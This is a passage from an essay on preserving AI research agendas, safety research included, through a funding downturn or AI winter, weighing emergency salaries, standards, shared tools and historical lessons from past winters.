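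Labs with several grants lost nobody to the funding gaps that Tham and colleagues studied. This supports having more than one funder, but an AI downturn could hit several of a lab's funders at once, which the study did not cover.

A small fund for emergency salaries would prevent many of these losses. Suppose a group's postdoctoral researchers cost $120,000 a year each, and five of them need three months' pay between grants. That costs $150,000, or 1.5 percent of a $10 million budget. But the group has to be able to pay it within weeks, without another round of applications.

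The second winter fits this pattern. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that he has seen no evidence of established AI professors leaving in large numbers. Grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for students and postdoctoral researchers.

Neural networks provide the best case for longer support. In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton and several colleagues persuaded CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to start a programme on them while the approach was out of favour (CIFAR, 2024). CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* page lists the programme's first renewal in 2008, four years before Hinton's group won the ImageNet competition. A funder that demanded a breakthrough within one grant period would have ended its support before that win.

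Keeping people employed doesn't guarantee that they'll keep working on the same subject. Avelino Gonzalez had a university post and trained a successor, Feras Batarseh, in checking expert systems, but Batarseh then moved on to other kinds of AI. Tracking where people go after their training can show whether a subject is losing researchers. If most of them want to stay but can't find a job in the subject, it has already begun to lose them.

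### What each measure would save

The measures protect different things, and some take much longer to arrange than others. The times below are rough judgments.

| Measure | What it mainly saves | Time to arrange | What could still end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and purchasing rules | methods | several years | no enforcement, or a revision that removes the clause |
| A body that runs or licenses AI | a team | years | new priorities |
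| Requirements that name no technology | the question | months to years | nobody devises a test for the next technology |
| Widely maintained software | tools | months | the platform loses its users |
| Faults and test sets | evidence | months | leaked or outdated questions |
| Reserves | an organisation | months to years | a long winter, or a change of mission |
| Training posts | people | weeks for emergency pay, years for permanent jobs | several funders cut at once |

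AI shares are already falling in late 2026, so the quick measures deserve attention first. A small group can afford to start fault records, portable tools and emergency salaries on its own. Standards begun now would probably be ready only for a later downturn, but they need less money once in force.

Combining measures, such as saving papers and keeping researchers, is also more useful than relying on one. DARPA's explanation researchers benefited from the old papers and from William Clancey, who had written some of them and could still say which ideas had failed.

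### How much one or two winters can teach

Two AI winters are a very small sample, and there may have been only one. Haigh reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. A few famous laboratories lost funding, and their members later wrote much of the history, but the wider field kept growing.

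Haigh also thinks the real winter lasted much longer than six years. In another column for Communications of the ACM, he describes "a two-decade slump" after the 1980s bubble. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Covering the gap in the example for twenty years would take $84 million, far more than a group of that size could save.

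This makes any forecast of the next winter's length nearly useless. It weakens conclusions about the measures less, because one winter contains many projects organised in different ways, and the evidence on funding gaps comes from outside AI. But projects in the same winter shared many of the same causes of failure, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent cases.

Survivors are also easier to find than failures. CIFAR's programme is famous because neural networks succeeded. Haigh describes another unconventional field of the 1990s, artificial life, which simulated evolving organisms and did not last as a unified discipline. Somebody may have protected careers there as carefully as CIFAR did. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* has the same problem. It records only three closures and eleven changes of direction among 129 people and organisations, but a small group that stopped work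 would leave little to record.

The objection is correct, and the best response is to give known failures more weight than known successes. EVA's trouble with Prolog, for example, should lower confidence in shared software more than another success would raise it. Even so, most of the known failures come from large organisations that published reports. Batarseh and colleagues wanted to consider each AI assurance paper's citation count, but gave up because many publishers had not indexed the papers consistently.

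### Whether some agendas should end

Keeping an agenda alive is a mistake if its subject no longer exists. Senator describes three ways a boom can end: in disillusionment, in an "explosion" that transforms the world, or in realism, where people learn a technology's limits and use it as one component among many. Under realism, some of today's research on language models would become routine engineering and some would become unnecessary, and researchers should be free to leave both kinds.

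It is hard to know which parts of an agenda to keep. A reasonable test is whether someone working on a different kind of AI would want the result. Records of how real faults escaped testing meet that standard, as do studies of whether explanations help people make better decisions, but most methods for comparing rules do not. A group closing an agenda could spend its last few months writing up such records and studies, which would cost far less than keeping the whole group going.

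Standards make methods harder to abandon, including bad ones. The IEC committee wrote its entry on AI with expert systems in mind, and engineers still argue about whether it applies to neural networks. Requirements that describe a result rather than a method would reduce this problem, as would an expiry date. Regular revision alone is not enough, because a committee can renew a clause without checking whether the technology it was written for still exists.

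### Whether a slowdown would help

Some people would welcome an AI winter because it would give safety researchers more time. *What happens if we have another AI winter?* quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's argument for expecting a slowdown around 2030. The largest training run cost about $5 million in 2020, and costs rose roughly 300-fold over the next five years. Another rise of that size would bring the cost to about $500 billion in 2030, which Kokotajlo thinks technology companies could not afford.

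More time helps only if enough researchers remain to use it. If a safety problem needs 100 researcher-years of work, a team of 20 would finish in five years. Suppose a slowdown delays dangerous AI from five years away to ten but cuts the team to eight. The team would complete only 80 researcher-years of work before dangerous AI arrives, so it would be less prepared than without the slowdown.

*What happens if we have another AI winter?* adds that safety researchers could lose credibility, because critics would treat a slowdown as proof that the warnings had been a moral panic. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post from 2025, also expects ridicule, but argues that AI companies would be short of money and public support, so campaigners could win restrictions that the companies would have defeated during a boom. The post proposes funding a movement outside the AI safety field to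 win these restrictions, but does not yet give the plan.

Readers of the post raised several doubts. One expected failing companies to find buyers and people to keep using AI. Another pointed out that a crash would leave a surplus of data centres, making computing power cheap. A participant in the discussion that followed worried that researchers would use the spare capacity to invent more efficient designs, since investors would no longer be pressing them to release products. Safety researchers might then face a kind of AI after the slowdown that their methods did not fit, as happened to the people who had learned to check rule bases.
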